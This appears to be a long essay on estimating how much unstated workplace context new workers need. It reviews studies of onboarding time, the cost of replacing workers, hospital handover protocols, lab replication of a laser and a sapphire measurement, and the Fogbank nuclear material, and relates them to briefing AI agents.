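Full output is harder to define in complex jobs. In a 2010 study of how developers become fluent in a project, Minghui Zhou and Audris Mockus found that the number of tasks a developer finished per month levelled off within a few months in small and medium projects and within a year in large ones. Once they adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks, output was still rising after three years, when their measurements ended. *Mining Micro-practices from Operational Data* (Zhou and Mockus, 2014) summarises the finding as three years to become fluent at the central tasks of a big project. A manager who counted finished tasks would conclude that a developer had settled in long before the developer was ready for the most important work. The area can't be calculated on the adjusted measure, because the curve doesn't level off within the data.

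Developers at Microsoft showed a milder version of the same pattern. *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires* (Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues) compared new hires in eight product groups with the median existing employee on three measures. New hires caught up first on code changes submitted, then on lines changed, and last on files changed, which calls for a broader understanding of the code. The paper gives only relative times because the units are confidential.

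Experienced developers took about 20 percent longer than recent graduates to submit their first change, and 22 percent longer to catch up in the number of files they changed. If onboarding time mostly reflected general skill, they should have caught up sooner. This suggests that much of what newcomers had to learn was specific to Microsoft or to the product. But senior hires may have received harder assignments, or spent more of their time on work that never appears as a code change. Many new hires also said that already knowing the programming languages and tools had shortened the process, so general knowledge helped too.

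Rastogi and colleagues also surveyed 411 developers who had been at the company for 6 to 13 months. About two thirds of those who answered the question said that poor documentation had delayed their first change. Others mentioned waiting for access and permissions, setting up their computers, and finding someone to ask. Those who had moved from another country needed time to settle in. All of these delays lengthen onboarding, but only some of them come from missing context.

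Good documentation would not have solved the whole problem. Zhou and Mockus use the term "micro-practices" for the small routines that a project's developers actually follow to fix bugs, test code or help newcomers. These routines are usually undocumented or documented incorrectly, and developers learn them by doing the work.

### The same surgeon in different hospitals

Watching the same person do the same work in two places separates context from skill more directly than comparing experienced newcomers with inexperienced ones. Huckman and Pisano (2006) could do this in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* because many heart surgeons in Pennsylvania were independent contractors who operated at several hospitals during the same few months.

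The working paper behind the article, *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (2003), covers every coronary bypass operation in the state in 1994 and 1995, more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In an average quarter, about 30 percent of the surgeons worked at more than one hospital. The measure of quality was whether the patient died in hospital, adjusted for how ill the patient was before surgery.

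Huckman and Pisano treat a surgeon's results as the sum of three parts: one that follows the surgeon to any hospital, one that benefits everyone who operates at a given hospital, and one specific to that surgeon at that hospital. Knowledge of a particular workplace would show up in the third part. To isolate it, they estimated how a patient's risk of death depended on the number of bypass operations the surgeon had done in the previous quarter, counting those at the same hospital separately from those elsewhere. They also controlled for the surgeon's and the hospital's overall records.

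In the simplest version of the estimate, one standard deviation more operations at the same hospital was associated with a risk of death 0.34 percentage points lower, compared with an average predicted risk of 1.8 percent. A similar increase in operations elsewhere was associated with a drop of 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. By the study's calculation, a surgeon with a typical mortality rate of 3 percent who split operations 60 to 40 between two hospitals could lower that rate by about 0.32 points by moving them all to the main one. If every surgeon in the state did so, there would be about 12 fewer deaths a year, out of nearly 600.

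General skill still matters. These surgeons had trained for many years, so a few more operations elsewhere could hardly teach them much about bypass surgery. But the finding does mean that highly skilled people can do measurably worse in a place they know less well, even when the task is nominally the same. An output curve might not show this at all, because a surgeon could perform the usual number of operations at a less familiar hospital while fewer of the patients survived.

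Familiarity may not be the only explanation. A surgeon who brings a hospital many patients may be able to insist on its best nurses and anaesthesiologists. Huckman and Pisano tried to account for this influence by controlling for the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations. Experience at the same hospital still mattered, but the difference between its effect and that of experience elsewhere was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13, compared with 0.03 before). In the published abstract, quoted by Healthcare Economist (2009), they call the evidence for familiarity preliminary. They also couldn't tell whether surgeons and teams learned to work together or suited each other from the start.

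If familiarity is the explanation, a briefing might supply only part of it. Established surgical teams can work with little talk, because the nurses know what the surgeon will want next and the surgeon knows what they can do. The surgeon could write down where the instruments are and what habits the anaesthesiologist has, but that would not give the team practice with a new surgeon.

### How much a model can pass on from records

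Customer support is at the other extreme, since nearly everything the workers do leaves a written record. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 human support agents, mostly in the Philippines, at a company that sells business software. The agents answered technical questions from small American businesses in chats that averaged about 40 minutes, much of which went into working out what was wrong.

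In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gradually gave many of them an AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. Its developer had trained it further on the company's past support chats, using data on how each chat turned out and giving more weight to those of the best performers. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to internal documentation, which workers could use or ignore. With the assistant, workers solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Those in their first month gained the most, about 0.7 problems per hour, while those with more than a year's experience gained nothing.

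Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that new workers solved about 1.8 problems per hour at first, with or without the assistant. Those without it took 8 to 10 months to reach about 2.5 per hour. Those who had it from the start reached that level in two months and exceeded 3 after five.

If output rose in a straight line in both cases, newcomers' total shortfall below 2.5 problems per hour was roughly 1.3 months of full output without the assistant and 0.3 months with it. So a fairly weak model, trained on old chats, removed about three quarters of the shortfall.

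That probably overestimates how much local context the records contained. The company did not assign the assistant at random, and workers who eventually received it were already solving more problems before they had it (2.0 per hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never received it). The comparison of months before and after access, which gives the 15 percent, is more reliable than the comparison of curves. The assistant also passed on general skills that have little to do with this company's software, by suggesting reassuring phrases and improving the workers' English.

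When the assistant broke down, workers who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they received it. This was true of workers who had followed its suggestions closely, but not of those who had mostly ignored them. Breakdowns were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that part of the gain was knowledge that workers learned from the suggestions and retained.

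The assistant shortened the work by about 10 percent on the two most common subjects, which made up half of all chats. The largest gain, 14 percent, came on moderately rare subjects, which a worker might not have met before but which appeared often enough in the old chats for the assistant to be useful. The gain fell to 11 percent on the rarest subjects, where the records were thin, and the assistant made no suggestion if it had too little information. Managers also met weekly with each worker and might explain a new software bug or a change in tax rules. A model trained on old chats could not have had information about either until someone added it.

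Giving context to workers who already have it can hinder them. With the assistant, the most skilled workers solved slightly fewer of their customers' problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the suggestions distracted these workers or led them to accept an adequate answer instead of working out a better one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also reports signs that AI can disrupt top performers' work.

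Few workplaces resemble this one. The company had a very large number of similar conversations and knew which had ended well, so a model could learn what good workers did even when nobody had written it down. The sales manager's analyst might find only four old quarterly reports in a folder, and nothing to show that the boss had stopped reading one of them after the first page.

### Official training times

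Few employers measure how a new hire's output rises over time, but government statistics give a training time for almost every occupation. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, uses a scale called specific vocational preparation, which measures how long a typical worker needs to learn the techniques, information and skills for average performance in a job. The scale has nine levels, from a short demonstration to more than ten years. O*NET uses it to group occupations into five "job zones". Zone 4, which contains many jobs that call for a bachelor's degree, corresponds to more than two and up to four years of preparation.

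The US Bureau of Labor Statistics breaks the time down further in its Occupational Requirements Survey. It asks employers what education, credentials and previous experience a job requires, and how much training new hires get. The training after hiring comes closest to onboarding time.

The combined figure has a serious defect as a proxy for unstated context. Specific vocational preparation, by definition, excludes the time a fully qualified worker needs to get used to the special conditions of a new job. The sales analyst would learn about the ledger, the merged regions and the head of finance during that time. The figure therefore covers mostly schooling and general experience, and a language model has already absorbed much of the knowledge they provide.

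Even the figure for training after hiring describes a whole occupation. It averages over employers with very different habits, and over all the tasks in the job. Tasks within one job can differ considerably in how much inside knowledge they need. Zhou and Mockus give an example from Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser, where volunteers who weren't developers helped to sort bug reports. They were good at filtering out invalid reports, and as accurate as developers at filling in missing details. But when they had to say which of more than 85 interdependent products a bug belonged to, they were wrong 29 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for developers. (Some of that gap will be programming skill, since tracing a fault through the code is a technical job.)

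Researchers have related O*NET's categories to AI, though mostly to judgements of what AI could do. *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) describes an analysis of 18,156 O*NET tasks, which found that most occupations include at least some tasks suitable for machine learning. It also cites an estimate by Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues that language models could affect at least 10 percent of the tasks of about 80 percent of American workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19 percent.

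Eloundou and her colleagues also compared exposure to language models across job zones. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, with or without additional software, could at least halve the time a person needs to do it at the same quality. Exposure rose from zone 1 to zone 4, then stayed about the same or fell in zone 5. If long preparation were a sign of context that AI lacks, exposure should have fallen with each zone. It more likely rose because occupations with long preparation involve more reading, writing and analysis, which language models are good at.

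This doesn't show that AI does well in those jobs. People and a language model rated the tasks from short, general descriptions that left out the details of any particular workplace. An analyst's task of preparing reports would get the same exposure rating whether the source of the data is obvious or known only to two people in the finance department.

### The three tests

Elapsed time alone doesn't separate context from skill. The installers' area was twice as large under one pay scheme as under another, with no apparent difference in context, and the support workers improved partly because their English did. Huckman and Pisano's design separates the two much better because it holds the person and the operation constant. An employer could do something similar by tracking the output of staff who move between teams. They keep their general skill, their knowledge of the company's tools and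 often their access to its systems, so a temporary drop in their output would mostly reflect what they don't yet know about the new team. A company's usual onboarding figures won't show this drop. Rastogi and colleagues, for example, counted people who had moved within Microsoft as existing employees.

A single onboarding time also doesn't account for differences between tasks. Separate curves for different kinds of work would help, and many companies could draw them from records they already keep. The curves would probably differ a good deal, since developers reached a normal number of tasks within a year but kept taking on harder ones for at least three. Even then, the curve for "quarterly reports" would average requests that leave out very different amounts of context.

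None of these studies gave an AI system the same tasks with and without the missing context, so they can't show whether new hires' learning time predicts where AI fails. The support study comes closest, but it measured how much a model helped people and did not report how far newcomers lagged on each subject, so it can't show whether the subjects that took people longest to learn were also the hardest for the model.

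The time new hires take to reach full output may overstate how much unstated context an AI needs. Much of onboarding consists of learning common tools and reading documents at human speed, neither of which takes an agent long. An agent also needs permissions, but a two-week wait for a password doesn't measure how hard the task is afterward.

Trust is different because colleagues must learn about the newcomer. A manager may check every figure in a new analyst's first few reports and none after a year. During that year, the analyst may also learn from the manager's corrections that commissions must stay out of the report. An agent with no memory of earlier tasks misses those corrections, however quickly it reads, unless someone writes them down for it. An employer's onboarding figure doesn't reveal a constraint gap like this one.

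## What it costs to replace a worker

Turnover cost includes what the employer spends on finding a replacement and what colleagues lose in the meantime. Onboarding time leaves out both because it starts when the newcomer arrives. Estimates of turnover cost run from about one month's pay to almost three years' pay, largely because methods differ in what they count.

### The parts of the cost

Suppose the sales manager's analyst resigns. The employer's losses fall into five parts, and only some of them have to do with missing context.

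| Part of the cost | In the sales office | Missing context? |
|---|---|---|
| Search and hiring | Advertising the job, reading applications, interviewing | No |
| Short staffing | Reports that nobody writes while the post is empty | No |
| Training and reduced output | Courses, slow work, a report from the wrong source | Partly; the rest is general skill |
| Effects on colleagues | Answering questions, adjusting to a new person, lower morale, higher pay for those who stay | Mainly the questions |
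| Loss of a good match | The old analyst suited the job unusually well | No |

Economists use "match" for how well a person and a job suit each other. Both sides often discover this only over time, and a briefing can't pass it on. A departure can improve the match if the person leaving was bad at the job or unhappy in it. Zubanov and Shakina (2023), in *Performance Costs and Benefits of Collective Turnover*, built a model that separates such gains from the costs of lost knowledge, disruption and administration. In one of the two retail chains they studied, the gains and costs roughly cancelled out. That chain may still have lost useful knowledge every time someone left, but its net turnover cost would not reflect that loss.

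### Surveys and case studies

The simplest method is to ask employers what they spend on recruiting and training. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) reports that the answer is typically about one month of the worker's pay, though some surveys give higher figures. *The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany* (Muehlemann) puts the cost of recruiting a skilled worker and getting them used to the job at over eight weeks' pay, or €4,700.

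Employers can report days of training more easily than lost output. Kuhn and Yu (2019), in *How Costly is Turnover?*, cite American surveys in which employers reported 6 to 19 days of training per new hire, and point out that nobody knows how much work the trainer and the trainee got done on those days. Researchers who tracked the output of new windshield installers and support workers found that they fell short by roughly 0.6 to 1.3 months of full output while they settled in. If those jobs are at all typical, one month's pay is too little to cover both that shortfall and the other costs of replacing a worker.

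Case studies add up the costs of replacing someone in one position, often at one employer. *Improving U.S. labor standards and the quality of jobs* (Bahn and Sanchez Cumming, 2020), a brief for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, pooled 31 such studies. The average cost was 39.6 percent of annual pay, but the median was 23.5 percent, because replacing a few physicians, nurses and executives cost about a year's pay or more. For jobs that paid less than the national average, the figure was 19.3 percent.

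The estimated cost of replacing a worker depends heavily on what the researcher includes. In a study of supermarkets, replacing a non-union cashier cost $736 in direct expenses and $1,550 once the researcher added indirect losses such as paperwork errors and customers who went elsewhere. A newcomer who doesn't know the store's procedures could well make those paperwork errors, so the $736 figure leaves out some of the cost of missing context.

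### Unexpected deaths in small German firms

Jäger and colleagues inferred the cost of replacing a worker from what employers did after a worker died suddenly. A sudden death is much less likely than an ordinary departure to be related to how the business is going. Managers push out weak workers, and people leave struggling firms, so a firm that does badly after a resignation may have been doing badly before it.

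The study uses German social security records on about 34,000 full-time workers who died before age 65 and worked at firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees. It excludes anyone who had been in hospital or on long sick leave in the five years before they died, since the employer might have expected the death.

For each worker who died, the researchers looked for a similar worker at a similar firm where nobody died that year. The two workers had the same age, sex and level of education and similar pay, and the two firms had the same number of employees and similar average pay. The researchers matched them on their characteristics four years before the death, so they could check whether the two groups changed in the same way in the years between. Pay and employment moved in parallel until the death, so the difference afterwards is a reasonable estimate of its effect.

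In the following year, the firms that had lost a worker made 0.4 more hires on average than the comparison firms, but still employed about a third of a worker fewer on average. The dead worker's full-time colleagues earned €187 (about 0.6 percent) more and were 0.43 percentage points more likely to stay. Over five years, the firms paid colleagues a total of €4,241 extra, or 13 percent of the dead worker's annual pay.

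An employer that could immediately hire an equally useful person at the going wage would have no reason to pay the remaining staff more. Fewer colleagues left, whereas more would be expected to leave if they had demanded more money because they were grieving or thought the job was dangerous. Promotions to fill the vacancy probably explain at most a third of the rise in pay.

The €4,241 is only what firms paid to hold on to people. To get from there to a replacement cost, Jäger and colleagues use a model in which an employer who needs one more worker can either raise pay, so that someone who would have left stays, or hire an outsider. A sensible employer does some of each, until the last worker costs the same both ways:

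w + (w − m)/η = m + c

Here w is the pay of existing staff, and m is the pay of a new hire, which the model also treats as the lowest outside offer. The parameter η measures how strongly staff respond to being paid more than m, and c is the cost of bringing in one more outsider, apart from wages. The term (w − m)/η is there because a raise also goes to everyone who would have stayed anyway. Solving for c gives

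c = (w − m)(1 + 1/η)

The researchers choose the parameters so that the model reproduces the observed changes in pay, hiring and retention. Their preferred values are €31,661 for w, €15,178 for m and 0.382 for η, so c comes to about €60,000, or 188 percent of annual pay.

This figure is sensitive to the assumptions. Firms paid new hires about €27,600, compared with the model's €15,178. Using the real figure lowers the cost to 146 percent, but the model then implies nonsensical demand for the firm's products. Matching five years of data instead of one gives 278 percent. A different assumption about how customers respond to prices gives 440 percent, which Jäger and colleagues leave out of their main range. The lowest estimate, 65 percent, allows for the possibility that colleagues earned more partly because they worked longer hours. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 8 to 155 percent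 of annual pay, and the low end is about one month's pay, the same as in the surveys.

The paper also includes a simpler calculation. Over five years, firms paid each colleague an average of €534 more and got an extra 0.022 years of work from each through better retention. That comes to about €24,300 for each additional year of work, or roughly a year's pay. This suggests that employers will pay much more than a month's wages to avoid replacing someone, though the figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the cost of replacement.

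Replacement was also more expensive in thin labour markets, meaning areas where the dead worker's occupation was relatively rare. It cost an estimated 192 percent of annual pay in thin markets and 87 percent in thick ones. The uncertainty is large, with 80 percent intervals of 63 to 899 percent and 26 to 350 percent, respectively.

Jäger and colleagues think surveys miss the cost of keeping coworkers, the loss of a good match, and the time newcomers need to acquire tacit knowledge of the firm. The last could explain why coworkers' pay was still higher in the third year, when the staffing gap had largely closed, since newcomers may take years to become as useful as the person they replaced. But firms may also find it hard to take back a raise. And if lost knowledge were most of the cost, the death of a long-serving worker should have raised coworkers' pay more than the death of a recent arrival.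 The estimated rise was €249 when the worker had been there for one to five years, €195 for five to ten, and €155 for more than ten. These estimates are too imprecise to establish an order, and among coworkers in the same occupation the rise was largest after the longest-serving workers died.

### Clothes shops with daily sales figures

Kuhn and Yu argue that studies of sudden deaths probably overestimate the cost of everyday departures, because a sudden death gives the employer no time to prepare and the worker no chance to hand anything over. They studied 186 resignations at 118 menswear shops, most of them in Guangdong, China. Each shop had a sales team of two to seven people, and workers had to give two weeks' notice before leaving. Kuhn and Yu had daily sales figures and the exact dates on which workers joined and left, so they could estimate the cost of each stage of turnover separately.

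A typical departure cost the company $1,654 in sales:

- $448 around the day the worker gave notice, when the team was helping to look for a replacement
- $452 in the worker's last four days, probably because people put in less effort
- $400 from short staffing, which followed only a quarter of departures
- $354 from onboarding the replacement

After subtracting the cost of the unsold clothes and adding small administrative and wage costs, Kuhn and Yu estimate that each departure costs $1,132, or 63 days of a salesperson's pay. Onboarding accounts for $230 of that, or 13 days' pay. If turnover rose by 10 percent, the company would lose about 13 more of its 378 salespeople a year, at a total cost of about $14,500, the same as a 0.6 percent wage rise.

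Missing context may explain little of even the $230 onboarding cost. Sales fell by about 13 percent in a newcomer's first four days and then recovered. The fall was about the same when the newcomer had already worked at another of the company's shops or in the surrounding department store. Kuhn and Yu conclude that the team mostly needed time to get used to a new person. They cite a similar finding for hospital nurses, whose teams did worse for a while even when the replacement was an equally qualified nurse from the same hospital. The evidence from the shops is weak, though, because the margin of error on the comparison is larger than the onboarding cost.

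Kuhn and Yu also found no statistically significant benefit from having the leaver still present when the replacement started, but their estimates don't rule out a large one. The newcomer's arrival cost the shop $98 a day in sales if the leaver had gone, and about $70 less if the leaver was still there. That difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, so having a salesperson who can show the newcomer where everything is might save the shop most of the onboarding cost or none of it.

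Onboarding also cost more in shops with above-median sales for their size, at about $139 a day compared with about $9 in the others, although the difference is only marginally significant. New salespeople presumably had much the same things to learn in both, but each hour of confusion cost more where there were more customers to serve.

### From money to hours

To estimate missing context from turnover cost, one would probably divide that cost by the worker's hourly pay. The table shows the results for a job with 1,800 working hours a year, assuming that the whole cost is context.

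| Estimate | Share of annual pay | Equivalent hours |
|---|---|---|
| Typical employer survey | 8% | 150 |
| Muehlemann's survey | 15% | 280 |
| Case studies, median | 23.5% | 420 |
| Case studies, average | 39.6% | 710 |
| Worker deaths, lowest main estimate | 65% | 1,170 |
| Worker deaths, highest main estimate | 278% | 5,000 |
| Retail study, all costs | 18% | 320 |
| Retail study, onboarding only | 4% | 60 |

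The estimates from worker deaths are about 8 to 33 times the typical survey figure. For the sales analyst, the survey figure implies a month of missing context, and the highest estimate from deaths implies almost three years. Part of the gap reflects differences between the workers. The Germans who died were mostly men who had been with their firms for about nine years, while the surveys cover a much wider range of hires. But the estimates from deaths are still about 4 to 18 times Muehlemann's figure, which also comes from Germany.

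Subtracting the survey figure from the worker-death figure does not isolate the value of tacit knowledge, because the difference also includes the raises for colleagues, the lost match and the model's errors, and nobody has separated these. It is also unsafe to apply the retail study's onboarding share of one fifth to other jobs, since an engineer presumably has far more to learn about a new workplace than a shop assistant does.

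Dividing the cost of replacing a worker by pay can overstate the time a company lost, even when the cost is known exactly. Wages were only about 15 percent of the clothing company's net sales, since shop rents took up much of the rest. The $230 for onboarding therefore equals 13 days of a salesperson's pay but only about 2 days of the sales that person brings in. The 2-day figure is the better estimate of the time lost, but calculating it requires sales data that most turnover studies don't have.

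### Whether the ranking of jobs is sound

A defender of the proxy could argue that replacement cost figures are useful for ranking jobs even if they are all too low. If a method leaves out about the same share of the cost in every job, it will still rank the jobs correctly. That would be enough for a principal who only wants to know which of two jobs needs the longer briefing.

Some evidence supports this. Equitable Growth's *Methodological Appendix* lists the case studies behind the brief, and within a single study the ranking of jobs by replacement cost often looks sensible. At a supermarket, replacing a store manager cost 47 percent of annual pay, a department manager 22 to 31 percent, and a cashier 15 to 27 percent. Of the two retail chains Zubanov and Shakina studied, the one where turnover cost more, a net 1 percent of sales, also relied more on what its workers knew. But these are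 only two companies, and they also differed in pay, training and selection.

The ranking of jobs by replacement cost is not consistent across studies. Replacing a registered nurse cost 2.1 percent of annual pay in a New Jersey study, 36 percent at a medical centre in the Southwest, and 131 to 141 percent at a large acute-care hospital. Depending on the study, a nurse ranks below a factory worker or level with a senior executive. How much a new nurse has to learn varies between hospitals, but surely not by a factor of more than 60. The medical centre's figure came from accounting records and left out overtime and lost productivity, which shows how much these estimates depend on the method.

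Even within one study, the ranking of jobs by replacement cost can depend on whether the cost is measured in dollars or as a share of pay. In New Jersey, the nurse cost more to replace than the factory worker in dollars ($1,200 against $760) but less as a share of pay. The order of two grades of executive at a consumer products company also reversed. For some positions, that study included the cost of moving house, which may help explain why executives were so expensive to replace but is unrelated to what they needed to know.

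Scarcity also distorts the order. In Boston's public schools, replacing a science teacher cost 69 percent of annual pay, compared with 34 percent for other teachers. Both have to learn the same school rules and timetable and many of the same pupils' names, so the difference is more likely to come from recruitment and support than from local knowledge. The German estimates for thin and thick labour markets are consistent with this.

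The worker-death method is particularly hard to apply to managers. After a manager died, colleagues in other occupations earned about €610 less the following year, perhaps because they got less done without someone to plan the work. The basic model uses a rise in colleagues' pay to estimate replacement costs, so it can't account for a fall. Ranking workers by the rise in their colleagues' pay would put managers at the bottom, although managers probably know more than most about what the firm wants and forbids.

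Scarcity and match also matter much less for AI agents, because a principal can start another copy of the same model at any time. A job might be expensive to refill only because few people nearby can do it, yet an agent that already has the skill might need hardly any briefing. None of these studies tested an AI system, so they don't show whether agents fail more often in jobs with high turnover costs. A ranking of jobs would also give the analyst's quarterly report and the spreadsheet conversion the same position, because both tasks belong to the same job.

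An employer could get a fairer ranking by using one method for every job and counting only the newcomers' lost output and the time colleagues spend answering their questions. Recording both in hours is easier and avoids converting them into money.

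## What written handovers carry in hospitals and laboratories

A departing worker can save a successor some of that lost time by writing a handover document, and the document's length is easier to observe than lost output. A long document seems to be a sign that the job needs a lot of context. Hospitals are a good place to check this, because staff hand over patients several times a day and researchers can count the minutes and the mistakes. Three cases from laboratories and factories show what can happen when a successor has little more than documents to work from.

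### Patient facts passed along a chain

In a pilot study of nursing handovers, Pothier and colleagues (2005) had nurses pass on facts about 12 fictional patients through five handovers in a row. Bhabra and colleagues (2007) ran a similar experiment with doctors. Both compared speech alone, speech while the listener took notes, and speech with a printed sheet. The table shows the share of facts that were retained.

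| Method | Nurses | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech alone | none, after only three handovers | 2.5% |
| Speech and notes | 31% | 85.5% |
| Speech and printed sheet | nearly all | 99% |

If people lose the same share of facts at each handover, the share that survives one handover is the fifth root of the share that survives five. By this estimate, doctors keep about 48 percent of the facts in one handover with speech alone, 97 percent with notes and 99.8 percent with the sheet. Nurses with notes keep about 79 percent. Notes seemed to work better for doctors than for nurses, but both experiments were small, so the difference may not mean much.

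The result for the printed sheet is close to guaranteed, because the experimenters chose which facts counted and printed them in advance, and each person only had to pass on the paper. This shows that writing preserves facts somebody has already selected, but not whether a real nurse or doctor would have selected the right ones.

Real patients also change while the sheet stays the same. A review of the orders for 100 inpatients at an academic medical centre in 2014 estimated that half of the patients have something out of date on their printed sheets after 6 hours on the night shift and 3.3 hours on the day shift. Most of the changes concerned medication. A sheet's length stays the same as its contents go out of date, so it doesn't show how much of the sheet is still true. An agent that trusts an old handover document can make the same confident error as one that trusts the records about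 a nurse's lapsed certificate in Ask2Decide.

### Fewer errors in the same number of minutes

The largest test of better handovers was of I-PASS, a training programme for resident physicians (doctors in specialist training). The name stands for the five parts of a handover: how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, a list of actions, what might go wrong and how to respond, and a synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) compared 10,740 admissions from before and after nine children's residency programmes in the United States and Canada introduced I-PASS.

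| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm nobody could have prevented, per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Minutes of spoken handover per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Errors fell by 23 percent and preventable harm by 30 percent, while residents talked for about as long as before. The researchers checked for five spoken elements, and residents covered each of them more often, so they presumably spent less time on less important things. Counting minutes of talk would therefore have shown almost no difference between the two periods in how much context one doctor passed to the next.

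The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the programme over the same period, so other changes could have contributed to the improvement. The steady rate of unpreventable harm is some reassurance, because it would probably have fallen too if the later patients had been less ill or the staff had recorded fewer incidents. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine sites. The programme also combined the list with workshops, observation and feedback, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the structure alone. The reported times cover only spoken handovers. The written documents may well have become longer, since they also included more of the required elements, although residents spent no more time at the computer.

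According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, a smaller forerunner of the study also found no change in the time spent on spoken handovers, and residents spent more of their day with patients afterwards. A 2023 follow-up led by Starmer introduced the programme at 32 hospitals, where harm linked to handovers fell by 47 percent, though that figure relies on residents' own reports. Maintaining the improvement may take continued effort. In one critical care unit, training and a standard protocol improved the content of the morning handover, but its quality fell back to the earlier level when a new group of untrained doctors arrived.

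Better handovers sometimes take longer. *Impact of Education on Trauma Patients' Handover Quality* reports that the average handover of an injured patient went from 1.22 to 1.58 minutes after staff received training and a checklist. The share of patients whose handover scored at least 9 on a list of 10 items rose from 7.5 to 63.6 percent. Staff conveyed much more with only about 22 extra seconds, which again suggests that a handover's duration is a poor measure of its content.

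The length of a handover also depends on who gives it. In *Handover patterns*, an observational study of critical care physicians, handovers lasted between 9 seconds and more than 7 minutes per patient. Differences between physicians explained 29 percent of the variation, though years of experience did not correlate significantly with duration. Some of the remaining variation must come from the patients, since complicated cases take longer to explain. But duration is an imperfect measure of a patient's complexity because it also reflects how long each physician tends to talk.

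Counting relevant facts works somewhat better. *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue Services and Pediatric Emergency Department* (2025) tested another structured format for rescue crews handing over children to hospital staff. The more key facts the crew passed on, the more the staff remembered shortly afterwards, with a moderate correlation of about 0.4 for both physicians and nurses. But counting key facts requires someone who already knows which facts are key, and a principal who could list them could put them in the briefing.

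### Laboratories that copied a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure when nobody else had got above about half that pressure. The laboratory had first run it in 1968 but kept the design secret for two years. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) interviewed the scientists at other laboratories who tried to build one and traced where they had got their information.

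The laser suited his purpose because it either lased or didn't, so it was easy to tell whether a laboratory had learned to make one. Money and general skill were not much of an obstacle. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for parts that any laser laboratory would have, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

Collins found no one who had built a working laser from written sources alone. Talking to a go-between who had not built one did not help either. The successful laboratories had been in contact with people who had a working laser, though even that was sometimes not enough.

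*Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, in Physics Today, gives an example of what the documents lacked. The laser needs a large capacitor, which stores electrical charge, connected to its top electrode. A circuit diagram shows that the two are connected but not how far apart they should be. A scientist working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the lead to the electrode would then be too long for the laser to work. A scientist who had visited another laboratory would have seen the capacitor on a metal frame close to the electrode, and would have built a frame too.

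The missing instruction, to keep the lead from the capacitor to the electrode short, would have added only about ten words to a paper.

Collins didn't assign laboratories to methods at random, and the ones that arranged visits may have been more determined to succeed. Some builders may also have kept details to themselves, and journals have limited space. So the failure of written sources doesn't prove that the knowledge couldn't be written down. The detail about the capacitor lead, for example, could have been written down.

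A later case is harder to explain by details left out of the written account. A group in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals ring for an exceptionally long time when set vibrating, with a quality factor (a measure of how long they ring) as high as 400 million. For about 20 years, nobody outside Moscow measured more than about 50 million. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and one of the Moscow physicists then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high measurement (Collins 2001, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*). The Moscow physicist returned to Glasgow in the summer of 1999, and after another week of work they measured more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

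The Glasgow team believed the Russian results long before they could reproduce them, because they had watched the visitor predict which changes to the apparatus would make things better or worse. That confidence was itself useful, because someone who doubts that a result is possible will give up sooner, and a written report seldom removes that doubt.

Some of the delay arose because the visitor was wrong about the quality of a crystal he had left in Glasgow. The team spent three weeks failing to get a good measurement from it. When they asked him about it, he checked the notebooks in Moscow, which correctly showed that the crystal was not as good as he had said. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), an editorial that discusses the sapphire dispute, calls the significance of knowledge passed on by direct contact "moot". Collins's cases make it hard to doubt that contact helped, but they don't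 show how much of that help a better document could have given.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The government made it in the 1980s, then stopped and dismantled most of the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, needed more of it to refurbish the W76 warhead. By then the agency no longer knew how to make it, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

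The agency recognised the risk early. It planned to build a new plant in time to relearn the process, to practise in an existing small pilot plant, and to develop a substitute material. GAO found that the agency carried out none of these plans properly. It dropped the substitute at first, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, having made it before. In its own review of an earlier warhead programme, the agency had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

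In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late. GAO puts the cost overrun at $69 million, made up of $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep an idle assembly plant ready.

TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes an article from a journal of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory that explains part of the trouble. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new version produced a purer material than the old one, and the warhead needed one of the old impurities. The original makers had never documented or controlled that impurity because they did not know their product depended on it.

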